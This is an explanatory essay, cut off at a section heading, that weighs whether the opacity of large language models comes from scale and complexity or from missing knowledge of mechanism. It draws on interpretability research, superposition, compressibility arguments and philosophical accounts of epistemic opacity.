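# Is the opacity of large language models a matter of scale and complexity, or a genuine gap in understanding?

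## What is known about a trained language model and what is not

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates a probability for every word that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. ChatGPT and Claude both work this way. The calculation is done by a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on stored numbers. There are billions of these numbers, and sometimes trillions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

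The companies that build these models can read every one of those numbers, but for most answers they cannot say why the model gave that answer rather than another. They discover much of what a new model does by trying it out. Researchers use the term "opacity" to mean that people with full access to a system cannot explain or anticipate what it does. They disagree about the cause of opacity but agree about how the models are made and how much of their internals can be inspected.

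### What people write and what training produces

Engineers write an architecture, an objective and an update rule. The architecture specifies the structure of the calculation, including the number of layers, their width and the order of operations, but not the values of the numbers used in it. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an architecture as a set of functions that share one structure and differ only in their weights.

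The model is trained to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in a passage of training text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1.

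The update rule is gradient descent. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope of the loss L, which is how fast L would grow if w grew a little while all the other weights stayed put. The rule moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. The weights start out random. The program predicts, calculates the loss, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to more text. According to Quanta Magazine, it makes trillions of predictions during this training. Later rounds of training use sample conversations and scores for good answers to turn the text predictor into a chatbot, and they change the weights by the same kind of rule.

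The part of a language model that people write can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of Python and remarks that "Everything else is just efficiency." His program trains on a list of names and then invents new ones. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the project, it uses 32,000 names, 27 tokens (the letters of the alphabet plus a marker) and 4,192 weights. Over 1,000 training steps the loss falls from about 3.3, the logarithm of 27, to about 2.37. This means the program starts by guessing blindly, giving the right letter a probability of just under 4 per cent, and ends by typically giving it around 9 per cent. A working chatbot takes more code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes another Karpathy project that produces a small ChatGPT-style model with around 8,000 lines and about $100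 of rented computing.

Nobody chooses any individual weight in this process, and nobody needs to know what it is for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities that result. A mechanism here means parts and their interactions, described so that one can see how they produce a behaviour. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared the situation for Quanta Magazine to gardening: you can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how a tomato plant works. (How the weights move during training has puzzles of its own, which Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.)

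### One token on its way through

When microgpt has produced the letters "emm" and needs the next one, it looks up the last m in a table to get 16 numbers, then adds to each a number that represents the letter's place in the name. An operation called attention compares the results with the numbers for the earlier letters and adds a weighted mixture of information from them, so the list for the last m also carries information about the e and the first m. The next step expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 16 again. The 64 units in the middle are usually called neurons. A final multiplication turns the list into 27 scores, one for each token, and the program converts the scores to probabilities and draws a letter, say "a". It then repeats the process for "emma". The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every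 input, while the weights stay fixed. A large model follows the same steps with thousands of numbers per token and many successive layers.

### Complete access, and what it leaves out

Anyone who holds the weights can read them all, record every activation for any prompt, change any weight or activation, and run the model again. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, which no neuroscientist has. Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might record the activations at some layer while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, paste them in while it processes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, the pasted activations carry some information about the location. Researchers have used this method to locate certain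 facts in a model, although they have also found that they can sometimes change the same fact by editing a different part of the model.

A full readout of a model is not an explanation of its behavior. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024) consider the extreme case, in which someone writes out the whole model as one mathematical function. That description would be complete and true, but in their view useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They call it the "re-description fallacy" to try to settle what a model can do by observing that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. A model multiplies matrices whether it gets a sum right or wrong, so this fact alone cannot explain the difference.

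There are at least three things that people want and mostly do not have, and they are easy to run together.

Researchers want to explain why a model produces a particular output. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, asked Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter and got one that mentions clover. Every word of the poem, including "clover", depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the weights. The calculation can be inspected, but Gyges doubts that this helps much, because a summary of it is usually either uninformative or still too long to take in.

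Researchers also want to explain general abilities. An explanation of how a model writes lines that scan, for example, would have to cover poems about bees and poems about tax law. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a change of aim within interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour, mostly from its internals. Much of the earlier work on large networks was about why a model made one particular decision, while "mechanistic" work is about how a model solves a whole class of problems.

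Researchers also want to predict whether a model will refuse or wrongly answer a request that nobody has tried. They can find out by running the model, but only for one prompt at a time, and a popular chatbot receives far more prompts than its developers can test in advance.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year can predict that it will correctly name the capital of France without knowing how it does so. Conversely, a correct account of how a model produced one answer may fail for the next prompt. Researchers have found models that handle variations of the same task by different procedures, in ways that Quanta Magazine describes as feeling arbitrary.

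Researchers differ on what it means to understand a model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Millière and Buckner require knowledge of the causal structure itself, meaning the component parts, their interactions and the organisation that gives rise to the behaviour. A rough account of a mechanism that lets an engineer fix a fault would count as understanding under the first definition but might well not under the second.

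### What philosophers mean by opacity

Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if that person could not know all of these elements, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because they have more steps than any person or group could check.

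A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need roughly an hour to work out the next letter of a name from microgpt's weights. For a model that uses a billion weights on each token, the same person would need more than thirty years to work out a single token.

Whether someone who had gone through all that would understand the model depends largely on what counts as "relevant" in the definition of opacity. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg said it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. If the relevant elements of a language model are its weights and activations, nothing is hidden and the obstacle is their quantity. But the relevant elements may be something the numbers make up together, as molecules make up a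 temperature, and then a person could read every weight and still not know a single relevant element. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) leans towards the second view and adds that it depends on who is asking, because learned parameters are the wrong kind of thing for many people to know about. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for neural networks, where people know some elements and not others.

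Opacity can also be classified by its source. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, distinguishes three forms. A company or state may keep the system secret. The people who examine it may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the opacity may arise from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful, because optimisation over many dimensions does not match the way humans reason.

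Developers have every number in their models and face the same puzzle as outsiders, so secrecy cannot explain the opacity, though it matters a lot to customers, regulators and outside scientists. Lack of skill is ruled out for the same reason. That leaves Burrell's third form of opacity, which includes both candidate explanations, the scale of the systems and the nature of the method, and leaves open which one is responsible.

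Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also leaves secrecy and lack of expertise aside and asks what exactly the experts are missing. She separates three kinds of transparency, drawing partly on the levels of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr proposed:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
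- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the input data.

One can have any of these without the others. Creel notes that a machine learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that learning produces. This distinction helps a lot in arguments where one side insists that we know perfectly well how neural networks work, a claim that is correct about the learning algorithm but mostly false about the algorithm it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the training procedure as transparent both as an algorithm and in its code, and notes that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. Creel says that someone who has a trained network's weights and an input can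 trace the response of every neuron through to the output and still not know why the output was correct or how much each neuron contributed.

Creel classifies this as a lack of functional transparency, and grants that, at least for smaller networks, we can in a sense know how the code implements the algorithm. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) holds that structural transparency is missing too, since it is not clear how the weights implement whatever the network has learned. The second view seems more accurate for language models, because it is hard to know how the weights carry out an algorithm when nobody can say what the algorithm is.

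Creel also disputes Humphreys's suggestion that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. She replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, so transparency "in principle" would be of no practical use. Successfully following one path from an input to an output also does not make the whole system transparent, because other inputs take other paths.

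### Features, circuits and superposition

If weights and single neurons are the wrong elements, researchers need better ones. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later work on the "representational opacity" of deep networks, which means that no one can tell how a network represents the thing it makes predictions about. Interpretability researchers have tried to study these representations using the idea of a feature, a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations. For example, a feature could be "this text is in French" or "the current word is a verb". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task, such as finding a relevant word earlier in the sentence.

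"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic and Harvard, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. They reject defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as a property that humans find understandable, which would exclude a real regularity in chemistry that a network might detect before any chemist did. They settle for a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

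Some neurons represent a single feature, mainly in networks that process images. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has two neurons and has to represent red, green and blue. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The network stores a colour by adding the arrows of its ingredients. To check for an ingredient, it multiplies the stored pair by that ingredient's arrow, entry by entry, adds the two products, and replaces a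 negative result with zero.

| Ingredients present | Stored activations | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one ingredient, the answer is exact. With two, both show up at half strength because each arrow points partly away from the other. Elhage and colleagues call such effects interference. With all three in equal amounts, the arrows cancel, and white becomes indistinguishable from black. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) are also indistinguishable, because both end up as (0.33, 0). The scheme works only if few features are present at once, a condition called sparsity.

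The first neuron's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue, so a researcher who watches only that neuron will find a confusing mixture, even though the code as a whole is orderly.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn such codes without being explicitly trained to. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

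More dimensions leave far more room, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate how many features can be present at once before the readout fails, assuming that each feature is either on or off and that the directions are suitably spread. With d neurons and n possible features, the readout identifies the features present with high probability as long as there are at most on the order of d/log n of them. Their guarantee that it works for every possible combination covers only about √d features at once.

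These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Still, superposition offers a concrete reason why someone can examine every neuron in a model and learn little from it. People who disagree about opacity can each use it to support their view, either as a code that more work and better computers will decipher or as a sign that researchers have been studying the wrong units.

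There are three views on whether large language models are opaque because of their scale and complexity or because of a genuine gap in understanding. On the scale view, people already know how these models basically work, but the computation is too large and complex to follow. On the missing-knowledge view, nobody has yet found the concepts or theory needed to explain the models, and studying their numbers for longer will not supply them. On the levels view, a model can be understood at one level of description and not at another, so the answer depends on what one wants to explain and why.

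## The view that only scale and complexity stand in the way

Each step in a language model's calculation can be understood on its own. Nearly all of the steps are multiplications and additions, and a schoolchild could check any one of them.

People who hold the scale view place the difficulty in the model as a whole, and they tend to conflate three claims: that there are too many steps to follow, that no description much shorter than the model itself exists, and that the parts affect one another in ways that make the outcome hard to foresee. Gyges, for example, calls the difficulty of explaining a chatbot's poem "a basic problem of scale", and later on the same page predicts that for some systems the only correct explanation will be the whole system. These are different problems, because more people or better computers would help with too many steps but not with the lack of a shorter explanation.

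### Too many steps

A model that uses 100 billion weights on each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. A person who did one operation per second, without sleeping, would therefore need

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years

to produce a single token, which may be only part of a word. To finish today, they would have had to start roughly a thousand years before anyone invented writing.

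Many of these operations don't depend on one another, so people could share the work. A million perfectly organised people would finish the token in a little over two days and a 300-token answer in about two years.

The training text is also too large for anyone to go through. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that one person working eight hours a day, at 30 seconds per image, would need over 40 years to check the labels in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images that researchers use to train image classifiers. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The reason for a model's answer may lie in that text. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining the course of a river by the motion of the water, without considering the valley.

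The arithmetic is right, but it measures how long it takes to repeat a calculation, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. Someone still has to explain what the numbers mean. Sarkar suggests that individual weights and activations may be at the wrong level of abstraction. Weinberg had the same worry about the molecules in a glass of water.

So the claim about volume has to be about the labour of explaining, and it has to assume that researchers can divide that labour, as they can divide the calculation, by each explaining a piece. If that is right, optimism is reasonable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without seeming daunted. This is somewhat too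 optimistic, since nobody designed the weights, but researchers do have far better access to a network than any biologist has to a mouse.

Researchers can test the claim about volume, because it also implies that a network small enough to work through by hand should not be opaque at all.

### No shorter description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that a program that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, which students come to understand by studying them. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording report that nobody they know feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

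Lillicrap and Kording explain the contrast in terms of compressibility, which is whether a description much shorter than the weights can account for what the network does. Tic-tac-toe is highly compressible. It has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go, in which two players place stones on a large board, is less compressible. They count only reasonably probable games and assume 800 moves with 100 options each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, games. A good player needs a very large number of rules, and the usefulness of these rules is "heavy-tailed", meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

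Lillicrap and Kording expect systems that handle many human tasks to be even less compressible, because the world is full of peculiarities. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. Nobody could derive the link between balloons and clowns from a general principle, so a system that knows about balloons has to store such facts one by one. They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify ImageNet pictures. Researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken networks made no sense to a human reader.

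Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument about today's largest models in their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The weights of such a model take up terabytes. People want an explanation they can hold in mind, which might be a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That is a billion times smaller than the weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a model that far, and argue that if someone did, it might mean the model was needlessly large and a far simpler one would do. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who was asked in 2018 about explaining why a network had seen a pedestrian in an image. He said that if there were simple rules for spotting pedestrians, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

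Gyges takes this reasoning to its limit, arguing that if a system is as optimised as possible, with nothing wasted, any explanation of what it does must be at least as large as the system itself. If such a system is also very large, nobody can understand it.

The shortest description of a current model must be shorter than its weights, because some of those weights are redundant. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often behave largely the same after someone removes entire layers. Sarkar describes the "lottery ticket hypothesis", on which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. This redundancy refutes only the strictest form of the claim, since a model a tenth of the size would still be far too long to read.

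Hinton's remark is also weaker than it sounds. Programmers failed for decades to write down rules for spotting pedestrians, which shows that the rules are too complicated to think up at a desk. It doesn't show how long an account of a network that can already spot them would have to be. The account could be much longer than a paragraph and still much shorter than a terabyte. A thousand textbooks of a thousand pages each come to a few gigabytes of text, well under one per cent of a terabyte, and people can understand some of chemistry without holding all of it in short-term memory.

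Go is an awkward example too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. The standard mathematical measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure AlphaZero's weights are extremely compressible, because a short program could reproduce them from the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed number that generates the random choices made in training. But that program wouldn't explain why AlphaZero made a particular move.

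*From Entropy to Epiplexity* treats this as a paradox about information and proposes to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. For the scale view, the consequence is that the claim needs restating. A short description of a Go-playing network does exist, but it is useless to a person, because getting from it to a move takes a vast amount of calculation. What may not exist is a description that is both short and quick to use. That is more plausible, and also much harder to prove. (A language model is different in one respect: its recipe includes an enormous body of text, so even the useless description is long.)

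### What mathematicians have proved

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that no explanation of a system that performs well in a complex environment can be both short and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of each of the system's possible outputs.

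The reasoning is about storage. Suppose someone has an explanation of how a model responds to a prompt x. From it they can calculate Q(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y. A standard code can then pick out one particular answer using about −log₂ Q(y | x) further bits, so that likely answers cost few bits and unlikely ones cost many. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the answer. They therefore cannot be shorter than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Leaving out some small terms:

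length of the explanation in bits + (−log₂ Q(y | x)) ≥ C(y | x)

If the shortest program for an answer is 1,000 bits long and the model gave that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the explanation needs about 800 bits, or roughly 100 characters.

That is a short sentence. The inequality cannot require an explanation of any single response to be much longer than the response, because the shortest program for a response is never much longer than the response itself, since a program can simply contain the text and print it. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of a whole model must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for any one prompt. A bound that covered many responses together would presumably be higher, but the current theorem gives a bound far below a terabyte.

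Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can calculate in practice how complex an environment is. They hypothesize that human language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, on the grounds that programs wrote poorly before large language models. They leave the limits on incomplete explanations to future work, and recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that are important for its use.

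Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be a program for the same function, so it could not be shorter than that. But the inputs on which they differ could be as rare as one in a trillion. Rao separates the worst error over all possible inputs from the average error over the inputs people use, and shows that an explanation for one region of inputs can be far simpler than an explanation for all of them.

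These proofs also assume that an explanation must be a compact working copy of the model. Rao defines an explanation as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs, and Suzuki and Wang require that a program can recover the model's behaviour from it. But an explanation doesn't have to reproduce what it explains, just as a cardiologist can explain how the heart works without building one.

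Lillicrap and Kording set a similar standard. They would count an "intermediate language" for trained networks as useful if it let people write a powerful Go program or image classifier without training a network. They don't rule out that someone will find one. But people could understand a good deal about a network long before they could write its replacement by hand.

### Whether an explanation has to cover the edge cases

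Hendrycks and Hiscott insist on rare inputs because risks often arise there. They hold that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and an explanation that keeps only the main patterns leaves these cases out. They also see a psychological danger, and quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that explaining leads learners to search for general patterns and so may cause them to overlook exceptions. A developer with a neat principle about when a model refuses harmful requests might well trust that principle on an oddly worded request where it fails.

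This is a good argument against relying on short explanations for safety, but a much weaker argument that they explain nothing. Someone who knows that English nouns usually take an "s" in the plural, but has never seen the word "oxen", will get that plural wrong, yet they still understand something true about English. They would need another fact to explain "oxen", and that fact is also short.

A telephone directory makes the same point from the other side. The numbers in it follow hardly any pattern, so nobody could write a much shorter book that contains the same information. Yet everyone understands how a directory works, because a sentence or two explains how to find a number and what it is for. An object can be incompressible without being opaque. (AlphaZero's recipe is the reverse case, a short description that leaves its reader in the dark.)

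Lillicrap and Kording come close to this view when they divide a system's knowledge into compact principles and incompressible data. They count the architecture and the learning rule as principles, and everything the network has learned as data. But what a trained language model has learned might itself divide this way, into a fairly compact set of methods for storing and finding facts and an enormous stock of facts. Then the methods would be worth explaining, and people could look up the facts when they needed them. Go is a less hopeful case because skill at the game seems to consist of the long tail of rules.

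If each edge case can have its own short explanation, the complete explanation of a model might be very long but still consist of readable parts. Nobody would have to know all of it at once, so the problem would again be one of volume, and more labour would help. This works only if people can understand each part without the rest, and the parts of a neural network affect one another a great deal.

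### Small causes and large effects in training

Systems can be hard to anticipate even when they are small and have short descriptions. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of an animal population from one generation to the next:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population size on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 develop as follows.

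| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 7 | 0.918 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

A person with a pocket calculator can do all of this in a few minutes, and the rule fits on one line, so the difficulty is not the amount of calculation or the length of the description. Even so, no one would guess from looking at the rule that if two populations differed by 0.01 at the start, one would be near its maximum ten generations later and the other near the middle.

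Stein and Raidl argue that the training of a neural network is a complex system in this sense because it has three features. The first is sensitivity to how training begins. Engineers draw the initial weights at random from a probability distribution, and the choice of distribution can matter a lot. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned with one distribution but failed to learn with another that differed in a single parameter. In another experiment, the choice changed the error rate on new images by up to 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the winning error rate in the annual ImageNet contest fell between 2012 and 2017. These experiments compared ways of choosing the starting weights, so they don't show that a small change to one weight would lead to a very different result, as a small change to the starting population does in the logistic map.

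Training also involves feedback. How much and in which direction each weight changes depends on the current values of all the other weights, and its change then affects how the others change. This is a little like predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how many the predators catch and the catch changes the number of prey. Stein and Raidl suggest this feedback may be one reason researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of how the weights in realistic networks develop.

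Finally, training depends on the data and the order in which the network sees them. Stein and Raidl cite a study by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, altered the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. In a study of networks that learned to classify shapes, the results depended on when the researchers switched from easy examples to hard ones.

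Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the comparison with nature fails in one respect. A meteorologist can't measure the state of the atmosphere exactly or be sure of having the right equations. With a neural network, the learning algorithm is the law of motion, and researchers have it in full, along with the starting weights and the data. They can repeat the experiment as often as they like. But they lack "pragmatic" understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of a result without doing the exact calculation. They often guess at a setting and run the training to see what happens.

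This goes further than a complaint about size, because the difficulty would remain even for someone with unlimited patience who wanted to know the result in advance. But it concerns how training produces a model, while most of the puzzles about chatbots concern the finished model. An unpredictable process can still have a result that is easy to inspect. For example, nobody can predict the order of a well-shuffled deck of cards, but anyone can read it afterwards. Stein and Raidl think a better understanding of training would probably help explain the finished model too. This is plausible, though their evidence comes largely from image classifiers. A separate question about prediction is whether a trained model is so sensitive to its *prompt* that one can only run it and see, a property called computational irreducibility.

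### What to study instead

The three claims lead to different advice. If volume is the problem, researchers should keep explaining models piece by piece, with help from computers. If training is too sensitive to predict, they can still run it, observe what happens, and hope for a theory of its broad features. But if a strict form of incompressibility is true, no short explanation exists, and researchers would have to explain something else.

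Lillicrap and Kording suggest understanding the recipe for a network, meaning its architecture, objective and learning rule. These fit into a few equations, and someone who knows them can build variants and apply them to new problems, whereas the weights of one trained network are of little use except for the exact task it already performs. This is sound advice for engineers, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave one person a wrong answer, because the same recipe also produces the right answers. Judging by Stein and Raidl's evidence, even experts who know the recipe often can't predict what it will produce.

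Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying the finished model from the top down, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules and most psychologists explain a person's behaviour without adding up the contribution of every neuron. They want researchers to put less effort into tracing neurons and circuits, which they think has produced almost nothing useful so far, even with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for pulling features out of activations. They favour more work on representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to some characteristic of the model, such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report that it has made models more honest and more robust to adversarial attacks, and has made them unlearn knowledge that people could misuse. They describe this work as their own, so their report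 is not independent evidence.

The recommendation is in some tension with the argument about the terabyte and the paragraph. If a researcher can find a pattern for honesty and adjust it to change how honest the model is, then there is a short description of something important about that model. The description would leave out edge cases, as any short description must, but Hendrycks and Hiscott evidently consider it worth having. Their real objection seems to be to explanations built up from neurons and circuits, which leaves room for short explanations of other kinds.

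Lillicrap and Kording doubt the analogy with gases. They argue that temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are alike, are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. In a brain, each cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. They grant that a rough higher-level description may help with something like eye movements, but they don't believe such a description could perform a brain's tasks in a domain as messy as everyday life.

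The parts of a trained network are not interchangeable, but higher-level descriptions don't always require interchangeable parts. Individual foxes and hares differ too, and ecologists can still write equations for how the two populations rise and fall together. Stein and Raidl mention this case and think that finding the right coarse level of description could be a promising route for machine learning. But the population equations can't predict which hare a particular fox will catch, and asking why a chatbot gave one particular answer is much closer to that kind of question.

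## The view that knowledge of mechanism is missing

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, says he does not understand how GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, can talk. His complaint is that he has no working idea of how anything could do this, not that he lacks an accurate description of every part. A 17th-century scholar shown a Toyota Corolla would likewise have no idea how it could move. A drawing of every plate and cable would help the scholar little compared with a basic account of the combustion engine, in which burning fuel expands and pushes a piston, which turns a shaft.

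Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that an explanation of a large language model short enough to hold in mind would be inaccurate. Bushnaq thinks it is too early to worry about trading accuracy for brevity, because he doesn't have even a short, inaccurate explanation.

He proposes testing whether someone has this knowledge by asking them to sketch a program that can talk, in ordinary code and without an optimiser. An optimiser is the part of a training program that adjusts the weights, so excluding it stops people from leaving the hard part to gradient descent. Karpathy's microgpt fails the test even for the simpler task of inventing names, because its 200 lines do nothing useful until training has set 4,192 weights that nobody wrote.

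The test is too strict in one respect, because a person might understand the principles by which a model talks and still be unable to write out all the vocabulary, idioms and facts it needs. Someone who largely agreed with Bushnaq suggested that a handwritten program for a small artificial language might be enough. The test is also too loose, because a handwritten program might talk by a method that GPT-4 doesn't use, and would then explain little about GPT-4.

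### Whether there is an engine to find

Some people who replied to Bushnaq doubted that his program exists. One guessed that a short sketch close to what he wants might exist but would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account, if there is one, would be tremendously complex. Another strongly suspected that every language model is a vast pile of heuristics, or rules of thumb that each work in some situations. On this view, a model learns an elegant algorithm only where the task has one, as some arithmetic does, and the rest of the model has no comparable mechanism to discover.

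The discussion turned to models trained on simple children's stories. One with a single layer and 21 million weights wrote a story with passable grammar but a poor plot, in which a boy called Caleb starts eating an onion in the garden because he is short of food, and then appears with a magical lake. A two-layer model told a nearly coherent story about a bear who follows a bird to a mountain. Several people thought that fully understanding such a model would be a real advance, but one of them expected that rewriting it as readable code would yield tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled logic. The single-layer model takes up 84 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so the code might be no shorter than the model.

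Researchers have found heuristics of this kind in real models, so the suspicion is reasonable. But it doesn't fully answer Bushnaq. A model with a million rules of thumb still needs a way to select the ones that apply to the current sentence and resolve conflicts between them, and that process could have a short explanation even if the rules don't.

The heap of heuristics exposes a weakness in his test. If talking takes a hundred megabytes of rules, there would be too many for anyone to write the program by hand, even if they understood each rule perfectly. So the fact that nobody can pass the test does not show that a concept is missing, although a pass would show that someone had found one.

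Another reply came from one of the people behind compact proofs, a project that AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents as a way to grade interpretability by whether it helps to prove things about a model. The reply was that people already know the building blocks of neural networks, which are floating-point operations (a computer's arithmetic on numbers with decimals). Similarly, a scholar who knew that sparks ignite petrol and that burning petrol expands could read a frame-by-frame account of the Corolla and would eventually be convinced that it can move. On this view, the only remaining task would be to make the explanation small enough for one person to hold in mind.

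This is the scale view again, and the comparison with a car makes it look stronger than it is. Describing a car in terms of pistons and valves already divides it into parts with distinct functions, whereas floating-point operations are more like the movements of the car's atoms. The scholar who has watched a Corolla drive past is also already convinced that it can move, just as everyone who has used a chatbot knows that it can talk.

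The same person also objected that the discussion measured the wrong length, and that the thing to compress is the complete record of running the network on all its training text, rather than the list of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, that record has about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ steps, which is 20 trillion times the number of weights. Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, also treat compression as a measure of understanding. For example, someone who knows that a calculator adds digit by digit and carries can verify that it adds four-digit numbers correctly by checking a hundred single-digit sums and the carrying rule, instead of trying all 100 million pairs.

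That answers Hendrycks and Hiscott better than it answers Bushnaq. By this standard, an explanation could be far longer than a paragraph and still save an enormous amount of work. But shortening the record requires noticing the equivalent of carrying, and Bushnaq says he can't do this for talking.

### Whether such ignorance is new

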